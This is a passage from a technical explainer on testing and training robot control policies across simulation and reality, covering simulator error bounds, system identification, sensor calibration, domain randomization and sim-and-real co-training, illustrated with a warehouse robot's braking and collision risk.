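MMRV is particularly unsuitable for rare harm because it depends on the size of the real difference between policies. Suppose one policy injures somebody in one run per million and another does so in ten runs per million. A simulator that ranks them in the wrong order has an MMRV of 0.000009, which looks excellent. A safety comparison should report the ratio of the failure rates, and whether the simulation makes each policy look more or less dangerous than it is.

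### How small errors swamp rare events

A developer can check mathematically whether a simulator that is nearly right at every step also gives a nearly right accident rate. Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulator's predictions for the next step are within a total variation distance e of reality. This means that the simulated and real probabilities of any next-step event differ by at most e.

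Simulated and real runs can then be matched in such a way that, at each step, a pair that has agreed so far separates with probability at most e. The pair stays identical for T steps with probability at least (1 − e)^T. The probability of a collision, or any other event within those T steps, can therefore differ between simulation and reality by at most

1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ T × e

If the error per step, e, is 0.0001 and a run lasts 1,000 steps (100 seconds at ten decisions a second), the bound is about 0.1. That is 100,000 times a target of one collision per million runs. Even if the robot never collides in simulation, the bound allows a collision in nearly one real run in ten. To guarantee an error of no more than one in a million, e would have to be at most one in a billion.

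This is a worst case, in which almost every discrepancy leads to a collision. For example, a real scanner might miss a person directly in front of the robot once every 10,000 steps, while the simulated scanner never does. Most discrepancies are less harmful. If a wheel slips slightly more than in simulation, the robot can usually correct its path at the next step. The real difference in collision rates is therefore probably far below the bound, but the size of the error per step doesn't show how far.

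Total variation is also very strict for continuous motion. If a simulator predicts an exact position that is always off by a hundredth of a millimetre, the distance is 1, the maximum, even though the error is harmless. Developers can therefore rarely establish a useful value of e for a whole robot.

An average error per step may be easier to estimate, but it can be more misleading. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as an average over the states and actions that occur in reality, so common situations dominate it. Suppose a person is in the robot's path in one step out of 100,000. A simulator completely wrong in those steps and perfect in all others would have an average error of only 0.00001, but its estimate of the collision rate would be worthless. The warehouse developer should measure errors separately for dangerous moments, such as hard stops with a full load and people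 appearing at close range.

### When most simulated failures are false alarms

A simulator whose individual verdicts are usually right can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the real robot would fail in one run out of 1,000. The simulation catches 80 percent of these failures, but it also wrongly fails 1 percent of the good runs. In 100,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Real robot would fail | Real robot would pass | Total |
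|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Passes in simulation | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 simulated failures, about 7 percent, are real. If engineers retrain the policy to remove all of them, they will spend most of their effort on faults in the simulator. The simulated failure rate is also almost eleven times the real one.

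The problem is hard to see from the overall agreement rate. The simulated and real verdicts match in 99 percent of runs, but a program that passed every run without simulating anything would match in 99.9 percent. The simulation is still useful, because a pass lowers the chance of a real failure from one in 1,000 to about one in 5,000, but 20 dangerous runs remain among the passes.

With the same error rates, a much larger share of simulated failures are real when the test situations are difficult. If the real robot would fail in one run out of ten, that share is about 90 percent. Developers therefore can't assume that the share from deliberately hard tests also applies to ordinary operation.

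Measuring the 80 percent detection rate is also difficult, because engineers need cases in which the real robot fails. At one failure per 1,000 ordinary runs, they would need about 20,000 real runs to collect 20 failures. If the simulation reproduced 16 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would still extend from 56 to 94 percent. Staged tests with dummies produce failures faster, but the simulator may reproduce those failures better or worse than the ones that occur in service.

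### Policies that exploit a simulator's errors

Simulated tests are especially likely to give false confidence in a policy trained in the same simulator, because training also rewards motions that score well only through a modelling error. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that running such a policy on a real robot can endanger people nearby.

Suppose the simulated warehouse robot can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, but the real one can brake at only 2. The old policy starts braking 0.8 metres from a person. From 1.5 metres per second, the simulated robot stops 35 centimetres from the person and the real one stops 24 centimetres away, so both pass the test. The developer might conclude that the simulator is good enough.

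The new policy earns a higher reward for finishing its picks quickly, and it learns in the simulator that it can wait until the robot is 0.5 metres from the person before braking. The simulated robot stops 5 centimetres from the person. The real robot needs 56 centimetres to stop, so it hits the person at 0.5 metres per second. The error in the simulated brakes already existed, but it did not matter until a policy learned to depend on it.

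Testing the new policy in the same simulator would hide the danger, because the simulated brakes would be too strong in every test. This would be true even if engineers used thousands of aisles and human movements that the policy had never encountered in training. Tests on unseen scenarios can show that a policy has memorised its training situations, but not that it depends on an error present in every simulated scenario.

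Paired tests of an old policy therefore give only limited evidence of the simulator's accuracy for a new one. The developer should repeat them with the new policy, particularly where it brakes later, moves faster or passes closer than the old one. The developer can also measure the real stopping distance and correct the simulator. Retraining after that correction may produce a policy that relies on a different simulator error, so the developer has to check each new version.

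Running the policy in a second simulator could expose the problem if the second models the brakes differently, but not if both use the same optimistic figure from the motor manufacturer's data sheet.

### Whether failures carry over

Stocco and colleagues tested whether their model car would fail in reality when it failed in simulation. They altered the camera images during driving in 19 ways, each at five levels of severity, and ran one lap for each of the three networks. This produced 285 pairs of simulated and real laps. Adding up their results gives these numbers of laps without a failure:

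| Change to the images | Simulated car | Real car | Laps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15 | 17 | 60 |
| Blur | 21 | 13 | 75 |
| Weather effects | 4 | 7 | 60 |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 18 | 7 | 45 |
| Loss of detail | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| All | 88 | 79 | 285 |

The overall failure rates were close, at 69 percent in simulation and 72 percent in reality, but the individual results agreed less well. The outcome was equally severe in 58 percent of pairs, worse on the real car in 27 percent and worse in simulation in 15 percent. In the researchers' breakdown, the real car failed in 25 of the 86 cases that passed in simulation, or 29 percent. Roughly 18 false alarms, where the car failed only in simulation, largely offset these missed failures in the total.

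The simulator greatly underestimated how often changes in brightness, contrast and saturation caused failures, but slightly overestimated how often loss of detail did. A single correction factor for the overall failure rate would therefore have made some of its estimates worse.

The results were different when the researchers deliberately attacked the networks by adding to the images a pattern designed to steer the car off course. In 36 pairs of laps, the outcome was worse in simulation in 16 and never worse on the real car, so for this kind of test the simulator mainly produced false alarms. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variation and noise in real images, which made the pattern less effective.

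The researchers trained one network on simulated images and another on real images, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the networks rather than from the simulator. The small car also drove on an empty track, with no other road users to respond to. The experiment shows that a carefully matched simulator can miss many failures, but it doesn't measure the miss rate for full-sized vehicles or warehouse robots.

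The study also suggests a way to use real tests more efficiently. The researchers estimated each network's uncertainty by measuring how much its steering predictions varied when they randomly switched off parts of it. Repeating only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty in real tests would have avoided 44 of the 86 real tests and still found 21 of the 25 hidden failures. The four missed failures are a reason to repeat at least a random sample of the low-uncertainty passes as well.

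Different simulators can also produce different test results for the same driving system. Borg and colleagues, cited by Stocco and colleagues, found low agreement between two simulation platforms, although they did not compare either with a physical car. When simulators disagree, at least one is misrepresenting the situation, so disagreement can help engineers choose what to test physically. Agreement is weaker evidence because the simulators may share the same errors, and Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that it does not establish agreement with physical outcomes.

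A single simulator can give different results when engineers repeat the same test. Amini, Naseri and Nejati, cited by Lambertenghi and colleagues, examined such "flaky" simulators for driving. The policy can also add variation, since some policies generate their actions partly at random. Li and colleagues averaged the success rates of one such policy over three random seeds.

Suppose a simulated robot hits a dummy in 30 percent of repeated runs of the same situation. It has a 70 percent chance of passing a single run and a 17 percent chance of passing all five runs in a set of five. If the real robot also hits the dummy 30 percent of the time, one simulated run and one real run will disagree 42 percent of the time, even though the simulator has the correct failure rate. Engineers therefore need to repeat both the simulated and real tests before concluding that the simulator is wrong. Repetition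 reduces the effect of random variation, but it doesn't correct an error present in every run, such as simulated brakes that are too strong.

Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing the full table of simulated and real passes and failures, with routine situations listed separately from those close to the pass mark. Outsiders can rarely check such results, because 188 of the 235 studies in the review reported no publicly available code, data or other test material.

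The warehouse developer could begin by randomly choosing 60 of the new policy's simulated passes from a defined set of situations and staging them with the real robot and a dummy on a rail. If the robot passes all 60, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the simulated passes in that set are false. A test of this size would expose a simulator as unreliable as the model car's, in which 29 percent of passes were false.

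## Correcting the simulator with real measurements

If the real robot hits the dummy in a test that it passed in simulation, the developer knows that the simulator is wrong but not which part to correct. Engineers can often find out through system identification, in which they record how the robot responds to known commands, then adjust the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses, friction and motor strength, until the simulation matches the recording.

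Design files and data sheets give only rough starting values. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, expected errors of up to about 20 percent in the mass properties they took from a robot's design files, which left out cables and electronics. When the simulator's equations leave something out, engineers can train a neural network to supply what is missing. Both the corrected values and the trained networks are reliable only for conditions like those measured, which rarely include the moments before an accident.

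### A robot that stops too late

Suppose a lightly loaded warehouse robot is moving at speed v when its controller sends a stop command. If the brakes respond after a delay t and then slow the robot at a constant rate b, the robot stops after a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2b)

The developer's simulator has no response delay and uses a braking rate of 3 m/s² from the manufacturer's data sheet. From 1.5 m/s, the simulated robot stops in 0.375 metres. The real robot takes 0.1 seconds to respond and brakes at 2.4 m/s², so it needs 0.15 + 0.47 = 0.62 metres to stop. If a person is standing half a metre away, the simulated robot stops in time, but the real one hits them at about 0.75 m/s.

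Measuring the 0.62 metres doesn't reveal how much of the error comes from the delay and how much from the brakes. All three settings below reproduce that measurement, but only the middle one is right:

| Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Stop from 0.5 m/s | Stop from 1.5 m/s | Stop from 2 m/s | Impact speed at 1.5 m/s, person 0.4 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 7 cm | 62 cm | 110 cm | 0.89 m/s |
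| 0.1 | 2.4 | 10 cm | 62 cm | 103 cm | 1.02 m/s |
| 0.16 | 3 | 12 cm | 62 cm | 99 cm | 1.15 m/s |

An engineer who trusted the data sheet and adjusted only the delay would choose the last row. The simulator would match every test at 1.5 m/s, but the simulated robot would stop 4 centimetres too early when a new policy drove it at 2 m/s.

Comparing stops from two different speeds separates the causes. Dividing the formula by v gives d/v = t + v/(2b), which is a straight line when plotted against speed. Its intercept is the delay t, and its slope gives the braking rate b. However, this method is sensitive to measurement error. With stops from 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, a typical error of 1 centimetre in each distance would put the estimated delay off by about 30 milliseconds, nearly a third of its value.

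A better method is to log the time of the stop command and sample the robot's speed 100 times a second. The time between the command and the first drop in speed gives the braking delay to within about 10 milliseconds, and the slope after that gives the braking rate. Engineers should measure the speed with a laser or an external camera as well as at the wheels, because a skidding wheel can stop before the robot does.

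Developers need to separately measure the time between a person's appearance and the stop command. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes how to do this for a robot hand. The researchers moved the joints back and forth at a gradually changing frequency for 30 seconds, replayed the commands in a simulation without delays, and found the time shift that best aligned the two motions. The motors accounted for 12.6 milliseconds of delay and the depth camera for another 62.4. If the warehouse robot had the same delays, it would travel 2 centimetres during the motor delay and 9 during the camera delay, so a developer who tested only the brakes would miss most of the delay.

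### Fitting many parameters at once

A whole robot can have dozens of unknown parameters. Engineers begin by choosing motions in which each parameter has an effect that no combination of the others can imitate. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, measure this with a quantity that, for the braking example, is

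S = I_tt − I_tb² / I_bb

I_tt measures how strongly the recorded distances depend on the delay, I_bb how strongly they depend on the braking rate, and I_tb how much the two effects overlap. S is the information about the delay that remains when the braking rate is also unknown. If every stop is from the same speed, S is zero. With stops from 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, S is only 4 percent of I_tt, which is why a small error in distance causes such a large error in the estimated delay. More violent motion doesn't necessarily help, because it can raise all three terms together.

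Engineers then run the motions on the real robot and record the commands and the response. After that, a computer searches for the parameters θ that minimise the simulator's total squared prediction error:

θ̂ = arg min over θ of Σ ‖f(sₜ, aₜ; θ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

Here sₜ is the measured state at step t, such as positions and speeds, aₜ is the command, and f is one step of the simulator with parameters θ. A common search method tries a batch of values for θ, keeps the best and generates new ones near them.

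The last step is to predict motions that weren't used in the fit. In a simple example with two parameters, Shin and colleagues fitted a model to each of two recordings. The parameters had overlapping effects in the first recording but not in the second. The model reproduced both recordings almost perfectly, but the parameters fitted to the first were wrong and predicted a new motion badly.

Shin and colleagues fitted 60 motor and joint parameters for a real humanoid robot, the Booster K1. The simulator's prediction error on new motions fell by 14.4 percent when they used specially designed movements for the fitting, and by 11.9 percent when they used ordinary walking commands. Control improved only to a limited extent, possibly because some of the parameters that mattered could not be estimated from the robot's own sensors.

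Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, found a larger benefit. They fitted three joint parameters of a small walking robot using only its recorded motion, then trained one policy with the fitted values and another with the simulator's defaults. In ten seven-second runs per policy, the real robot walked an average of 1.64 metres and veered 27 degrees off course with the fitted values, compared with 1.12 metres and 109 degrees with the defaults. Because the defaults were untouched, the comparison doesn't show how the method would do against a careful manual fit.

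Kovalev and colleagues also found that the choice of motions matters when modeling a single motor. A model trained mostly on steady motion on a test stand had an average position error of 14.2 milliradians on new robot motions, compared with 8.7 for a three-parameter model fitted to the motor's movements on the robot. Similarly, data from warehouse robots cruising along an aisle would be of little use for modeling hard braking.

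Some simulator errors come from how the controller calculates forces rather than from physical parameters such as friction. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the team had to run the same controller on a real arm and in simulation before fitting friction and delay, because small differences between the two force calculations affected the motion. They reduced the typical joint error to under 2 degrees. That is good enough for many tasks, but an error of 2 degrees at the shoulder moves the end of a one-metre arm by 3.5 centimetres, which matters if a person's hand is close by.

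### A range of answers instead of one

A single best fit hides how many other settings would have fitted nearly as well. The Bayesian version of system identification returns a probability for each possible setting:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ)

The prior p(θ) describes what engineers believed before the test, and p(x | θ) is the probability of the recorded response x under parameters θ. Most simulators can generate responses but can't calculate that probability. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) avoids the calculation by simulating many settings and training a model to estimate the distribution of parameters from a response. Engineers then give the model the real recording. If they drew the simulated settings from a distribution other than the prior, they reweight the result to correct for the difference.

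Measuring one stop from 1.5 m/s would give the warehouse developer a narrow band of likely settings that includes all three rows of the table. The developer could test the policy across this band and find that a collision at 0.4 metres might happen at any speed from 0.9 to 1.15 m/s. Measuring a stop from another speed would shorten the band.

The result still assumes that some setting of the simulator matches reality. If a patch of oil caused the long stop and the simulator has no oil, more data will make the developer more confident in the wrong braking rate. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore estimates the physical parameters together with the error that adjusting them can't remove. Yu and Liu tested this method on a four-wheeled robot with a broken front axle. On snow, it estimated the front-left wheel's damping at about zero,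 which correctly indicated that the wheel was spinning freely.

### Learning what the equations leave out

Motors are a common source of leftover error because the path from command to force includes software delays, gears and internal controllers. Hwangbo and colleagues modeled this whole path with a small neural network for ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose joints contain springs. The network predicted each joint's torque from its current speed and position error and the same two values 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. The researchers collected the training data in under four minutes by moving the robot's feet at many frequencies while pushing it by hand. Recording 12 joints 400 times a second produced over a million samples.

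The network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres on held-out data from this session, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor that responds instantly. Policies trained with the network walked on the real robot and beat its speed record by 25 percent. Policies trained with the ideal motor model, or with a detailed model that the researchers had tuned by hand for more than a week, fell before completing a step.

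The method needs torque measurements, which many robots can't provide. An alternative is to correct the simulator's predicted motion directly. Engineers train a network g on the differences between simulated and recorded states and add its output at every step:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + g(sₜ, aₜ)

Residual dynamics, a learned correction to the simulator's predictions, can represent almost any error, including spurious ones. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested it on a humanoid, using a second simulator in place of reality. The correction reduced the body's position error from 81 to 68 millimetres when they replayed one second of motion. But when they retrained policies in the corrected simulator, the success rate on the hardest motions fell from 100 to 67 percent. They attribute the poor results to overfitting, with errors that grew over time.

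Their own method, ASAP, corrects the robot's commands instead of its motion:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ + δ(sₜ, aₜ))

If the real motors are too weak for a jump that works in simulation, the network δ learns to weaken the simulated leg commands. In the same replay, ASAP's error was 38 millimetres. ASAP may have generalised better because the simulator's physics still determines what the corrected commands do. To train δ, engineers start the simulator from recorded states. They reward corrections that are small and bring the next simulated state close to the recorded one. They then retrain the policy in the simulator with δ and run the new policy on the real robot without δ.

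Gao and colleagues estimated that correcting the simulation of all 23 joints of a real Unitree G1 humanoid would take more than 400 recorded motions. The movements overheated the motors and two robots broke, so the researchers recorded 100 motions and corrected only the four ankle joints. On the real robot, the average position error fell from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick in the training data and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a movement outside it. These are reductions of 18 and 30 percent, while the paper's conclusion cites reductions of up to 52.7 percent. Gao and colleagues compared ASAP with system identification only in transfers from one simulator to another, so it is unclear which would work better on the real robot.

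Better performance doesn't prove that a correction is accurate, either. In another test between simulators, retraining with random noise added to the commands also reduced the tracking error, though by less than ASAP did. A policy can improve by becoming more tolerant of errors in general, and that improvement doesn't justify trusting the simulator's stopping distances.

### Correcting simulated sensors

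Engineers can calibrate a simulated laser scanner in much the same way as simulated brakes. They place a dummy at known distances, dress it in different materials and record thousands of scans. For each material, distance and angle, they measure the average error, the random variation and the share of beams that return nothing. They then set the simulated scanner to match these measurements and check it on clothing and positions they didn't use for calibration.

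Engineers should compare simulated and real scans on how often neighbouring beams fail together and for how many scans in a row, as well as on the average share of missing returns. Suppose ten beams strike a worker's legs and 1 percent of returns are missing overall. If beams fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in 10²⁰. But if one worker in 100 wears trousers that absorb the laser light, the average is also 1 percent, and the scanner misses that worker every time.

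Water in the air causes both missing and false returns. The scanner's light crosses the mist twice, so a uniform mist reduces the returning signal by a factor of e^(−2kr), where r is the distance to the object and k depends on the density of the mist. If mist halves the signal from an object 2 metres away, it cuts the signal from 6 metres to an eighth, in addition to the normal weakening with distance. Droplets near the scanner can also look like obstacles. Engineers can estimate k and the rate of false returns by spraying water between a scanner and a fixed target. Road spray is harder to calibrate because it comes in bursts behind other vehicles, so a simulator that used an average density would leave out the moments when a car's scanner detects almost nothing.

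Engineers can calibrate a simulated camera's noise by photographing a grey card with the real one under several light levels. In a typical sensor, the variance of a pixel's reading rises roughly linearly with brightness, so a slope and an intercept describe most of the noise, but not the effects of automatic exposure. If a robot turns from a dark aisle towards a bright loading door and its camera takes half a second to adjust, the robot travels 75 centimetres with a nearly white image. A simulator that renders every image at the right exposure would not reproduce this delay. The final check should compare how often the person detector misses a dummy in real and simulated images of the same scene, because image changes that look minor can cause failures, as the brightness tests on the model car showed.

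In the field, engineers often don't know what the sensors should have reported. Yu and Liu trained their model in simulation, where they had both the true terrain and a distorted sensor map of it. On the real robot, the model generated several plausible versions of the ground, and they trained the policy on all of them. On rough ground, the robot completed 26 percent of its runs without the calibration, 52 percent when they fitted only the physical parameters, and 70 percent with the full method.

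With nine runs in each of three places, these percentages correspond to 7, 14 and 19 successes out of 27. The gain over the uncalibrated policy is convincing, but the increase from 14 to 19 could be due to chance. Yu and Liu had no exact map of the real ground, so they could judge the sensor correction only by the robot's performance. Their robot also retrains its policy while driving, so a warehouse operator would have to account for a policy that changes mid-shift and has not itself been tested.

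### Outside the measured range

The brake tests used a lightly loaded robot. If the real robot brakes at only 2 m/s² with a full load, it needs 71 centimetres to stop, but the corrected simulator still gives 62. Engineers could extrapolate by adding the load to the equations, but a heavily loaded robot may also tip forward or skid, and neither occurred in the light-load tests.

Learned corrections are especially risky here because their form doesn't force them to follow physics. Even in Hwangbo and colleagues' successful case, the network's error rose from 0.74 to 0.97 newton-metres on motions produced by the trained policies, which differed from those used to fit it. Kovalev and colleagues found that their more flexible models tended to fit measurement noise and that the accuracy of these models depended heavily on the training setup. A network with about 1,200 parameters reduced the error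 on new motions only from 8.7 to 7.5 milliradians. The three-parameter model may be better for a safety test because engineers can at least check whether its values are physically plausible.

Training can also lead a policy to operate outside the measured range. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a four-legged research robot, reports that a policy learned rapid, jerky leg motions that moved the robot forward in simulation but not in reality. The check on new motions should therefore include some motions produced by the new policy.

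Hardware changes too. If wear reduces the warehouse robot's braking from 2.4 to 2.1 m/s², its stopping distance grows by 7 centimetres. *TAM* (2026), which proposes a learned torque correction for robot arms, warns that motor networks may need refitting when the hardware, the load or the motor's condition falls outside the range of the collected data. The effect isn't always serious. Hwangbo and colleagues' policies kept working for more than three months of heavy use, even after the researchers added about 2 kilograms and fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff. But a robot can still walk well even if its stopping distance has changed by several centimetres.

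The developer could measure a few stops by every robot each month. These measurements would reveal gradual wear and show how much the 200 robots differ, which fitting the simulator to one robot can't do. The developer could then train the policy across the whole measured range and base safety tests on the robots that stop worst.

Ordinary logs can't replace these tests. With one 0.7-second hard stop per 1,000 hours, hard braking is about one five-millionth of the recorded time and would barely affect a fit that weights every moment equally. Engineers can give hard stops more weight, but it is safer to stage many of them in an empty aisle, with sandbags as the load and different amounts of dust on the floor.

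Some dangerous events are much harder to stage. A worker may stumble against the moving arm or try to pull a trapped hand free, and the force depends partly on how the worker moves. An instrumented dummy can't reproduce that movement. The simulator's predictions for such events therefore remain largely untested, even if it reproduces an ordinary stop accurately.

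## Training a policy on simulated and real data

Even a well-corrected simulator leaves a range of plausible values for the properties of the brakes, floors and sensors. A policy can still work on the real robots if it performs well across that range. To train such a policy, developers vary the simulated world, mix in real demonstrations and train on corrections that people make in the field. These methods have clearly raised success rates at ordinary tasks. There is much less evidence that they prevent rare injuries, so developers also add a safety layer that can override the policy.

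### Domain randomization

In domain randomization, engineers train one policy in many simulated worlds with different physics and appearance. They look for the policy with the best average score:

π\* = arg max over π of E[J(π, θ)], with θ drawn from p(θ)

Here θ is a set of simulator settings, such as floor friction and camera position, and J(π, θ) is the expected score of policy π under those settings. The engineers choose the distribution p(θ). The computer draws new settings from it for each training run and doesn't include them in the policy's input.

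The idea first succeeded in vision. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that with enough variety in training, the real world might look like another variation. They trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter.

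OpenAI applied domain randomization to a simulator's physics in 2018, when it trained a robot hand to turn objects in its fingers. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual procedure. Engineers first calibrate the simulator against the real robot, so that random variation around the calibrated values includes the real ones. They then often train a policy with memory, as OpenAI did.

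Current projects vary many properties of the simulation. *MolmoB0T* (2026), which presents the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2)'s manipulation policy MolmoBot, reports varying lights, surface textures, friction, inertia, joint damping and camera positions. The engineers also disturbed the demonstrator's movements slightly so that the training data covered more of the states a robot might get into.

Varying a simulation's appearance has a different effect from varying its physics. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) points out that if the right answer doesn't depend on a property, averaging over that property trains the network to ignore it. A worker is in the same place whatever the color of the floor, so a person detector should ignore floor color. But the right moment to brake depends on how strong the brakes are, so a policy that has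 no information about brake strength has to use one compromise for every strength.

### Choosing the ranges

If the ranges are too narrow, they leave out conditions that occur in real use. Suppose the warehouse developer measures lightly loaded robots and varies the simulated braking rate only between 2.3 and 2.5 m/s², with a delay of 0.1 seconds. At 1.5 m/s, the policy can learn to start braking 65 centimetres from a person, because every simulated robot stops in time. A fully loaded real robot that brakes at 2 m/s² would hit the person at 0.5 m/s.

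If the ranges are too wide, the policy can become too cautious. Suppose the developer includes brakes as weak as 1 m/s², and the robot often can't detect people until they are 60 centimetres away at the end of a shelf. To stop in time with the weakest brakes, it can approach at only 1 m/s. With its true braking rate of 2.4 m/s², it could approach at nearly 1.5 m/s. The policy would make every robot approach a third slower than necessary, even though none has brakes that weak.

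Aljalbout and colleagues state the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimizing the performance gap between simulation and reality. A robot that never moves would meet this objective, because it performs equally badly in both. Developers therefore have to check both that a policy transfers and that it does useful work.

Engineers should base the range of each variation on how it affects the robot's motion. Turning the shoulder by a given angle moves the gripper much further than turning the wrist by the same angle. MolmoBot therefore varied the starting angle of the arm's first joint by up to 0.025 radians and that of its last joint by up to 0.175 radians, which kept the gripper within about 10 centimetres of its usual position.

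Settings also depend on one another. If the computer draws load and braking rate independently, it will produce heavily loaded robots with the braking rates of empty ones. The developer can avoid this by drawing both from the same measured stop. OpenAI's 2019 work on a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube used ranges that widened automatically as the policy succeeded. This keeps early training from being too difficult, but the final ranges reflect what the policy can handle rather than the conditions the real robot will encounter.

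### When a good average hides a dangerous minority

The standard objective lets good results in common worlds compensate for bad ones in rare worlds. Suppose the developer trains three policies in 100 simulated worlds, of which 90 have a clean floor, nine have a dusty floor and one has spilled oil. The score is the number of picks per hour, with a large deduction for collisions:

| Policy | Clean | Dusty | Oil | Average | Average of the worst ten worlds | Worst world |
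|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 90 | −200 | 96.1 | 61.0 | −200 |
| Careful | 92 | 88 | 60 | 91.3 | 85.2 | 60 |
| Very slow | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70 |

Ordinary domain randomization would select the fast policy, even though it collides on oil. A worst-case objective, which uses only the lowest score, would select the very slow one. Averaging the lowest tenth of the scores would select the careful policy. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk. Engineers can train on it by running the policy in many worlds, sorting the scores and updating the policy only on the lowest tenth.

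Training on the tail requires the developer to simulate ten runs for every one that contributes to an update, and the result depends heavily on a few unusual worlds. The worst scores may also have nothing to do with danger. If crowded shelves slow picking more than oil does, training will concentrate on crowded shelves.

It is probably better to measure harm separately. The developer could maximize the average number of picks while keeping the collision rate below a limit on each type of floor, including oily floors. Extra fast picks on clean floors then can't offset a collision. But no objective can protect against a hazard missing from all 100 worlds.

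### Policies that adapt to current conditions

A policy that can infer the current physics from its recent motion can adapt to them instead of using one compromise for all conditions. Engineers can give it a memory of recent sensor readings and commands. They can also train a separate network to estimate the settings θ from the last second or so of motion, because the simulator can supply the true values during training. A heavily loaded robot speeds up more slowly for the same motor command, so the policy could infer the load and start braking earlier.

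A new condition can become dangerous before it affects the robot's motion. Suppose a robot has learned from earlier stops that it brakes at 2.4 m/s², so it starts braking 67 centimetres from a person. It then rolls onto spilled flour, where it can brake at only 1.6 m/s², but there is almost no sign of the change while it moves at a steady speed. When a person steps out, the robot brakes at the usual distance and hits them at about 0.8 m/s. The policy may detect the weaker braking within a fraction of a second, but by then the robot is already braking as hard as the floor allows.

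Engineers often draw the simulator's settings once at the start of a training run and leave them unchanged. A policy with a memory can then learn to rely on its early estimate of them, which can become wrong when a real robot picks up a box or enters a dusty aisle. Some training runs should change the settings partway through, including just before a person appears.

An average test score also hides the problem, because a robot that changes its load 20 times an hour and needs two seconds to adapt each time is poorly adapted for only about 1 percent of its working time. The developer should measure collisions in those seconds separately. After each change of load, the robot could assume the weakest plausible braking until a hard stop in an empty aisle shows that it can brake harder. Gentle braking wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't reveal how much grip is available.

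### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Engineers can also train a policy to imitate simulated and real demonstrations at the same time, which they call co-training. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, combine the imitation errors on the two sources:

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

The mixing weight α is the probability of drawing each training example from simulation. Suppose the warehouse developer has 50 real demonstrations and 3,000 simulated ones. If it simply pools them, only 1.6 percent of the examples will be real. With α at 0.9, 10 percent will be real, and each real demonstration will appear nearly seven times as often as each simulated one. A much lower α would repeat the same 50 demonstrations so often that the network might memorize them. *HyperSim* (2026), which has far more simulated than real data, sets α just below 1.

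Maddukuri and colleagues collected 50 real demonstrations per task for an arm in a kitchen and 20 per task for a humanoid at a table. They also recorded dozens of human demonstrations in simulation and used software to generate many more by adapting them to new object positions. Adding simulated data improved the robots' real-world performance by 38 percent on average, even when the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones.

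Simulated demonstrations mainly contribute variety, such as more objects and starting positions, while real demonstrations contribute true camera images, delays and contacts. To benefit from both, a network has to treat similar situations alike while still distinguishing simulated data from real data, according to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

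For example, a warehouse policy should recognize a kneeling worker in both simulated and real images. Training on thousands of simulated workers won't help it recognize a real one if its network represents the two kinds of image as completely unrelated. But if the network represents them as identical, the policy may brake at the distance that suits the simulated brakes instead of the real ones. Lei and colleagues call this harmful effect negative transfer.

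In a toy model with about 30 real and 3,000 simulated examples, the way the network related the two sources explained about 50 percent of the variation in error, while the mixing weight, α, explained about 20 percent. In experiments, robot arms also generally succeeded more often when the network aligned the two sources more closely, as long as it could still tell them apart. Combining techniques that encourage both properties raised success by about 20 percent. Changing α therefore can't make up for a network that relates the two sources badly.

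Other results are mixed. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) compared training on equal amounts of real and simulated data to training on sets with five times as much simulated data. The extra simulated data raised the real-world success rate of the XR-1 policy from 80 to 90 percent on one hard task and from 50 to 70 percent on another. The ACT policy never succeeded at either task with any mixture.

*Zero-HLM* (2026), a study of humanoids that walk and handle objects, found a case where real data didn't help. On one task, policies trained on 100 real demonstrations plus 400 or 800 simulated ones succeeded in 9 and 11 of 20 real trials, respectively. A policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone did better than both. The paper suggests that the remaining difference between simulated and real images limited the benefit of mixing the two. With 20 trials, the difference between 9 and 11 successes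 could easily be due to chance.

Mixing simulated and real data can also bias the reward estimates that guide reinforcement learning. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues tested this on a humanoid in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026). When real data were scarce, a mostly simulated mixture made the estimates more accurate. As real data accumulated, the mixture's error levelled off above that of real data alone, because the simulated transitions kept biasing the estimates towards the simulator's incorrect physics.

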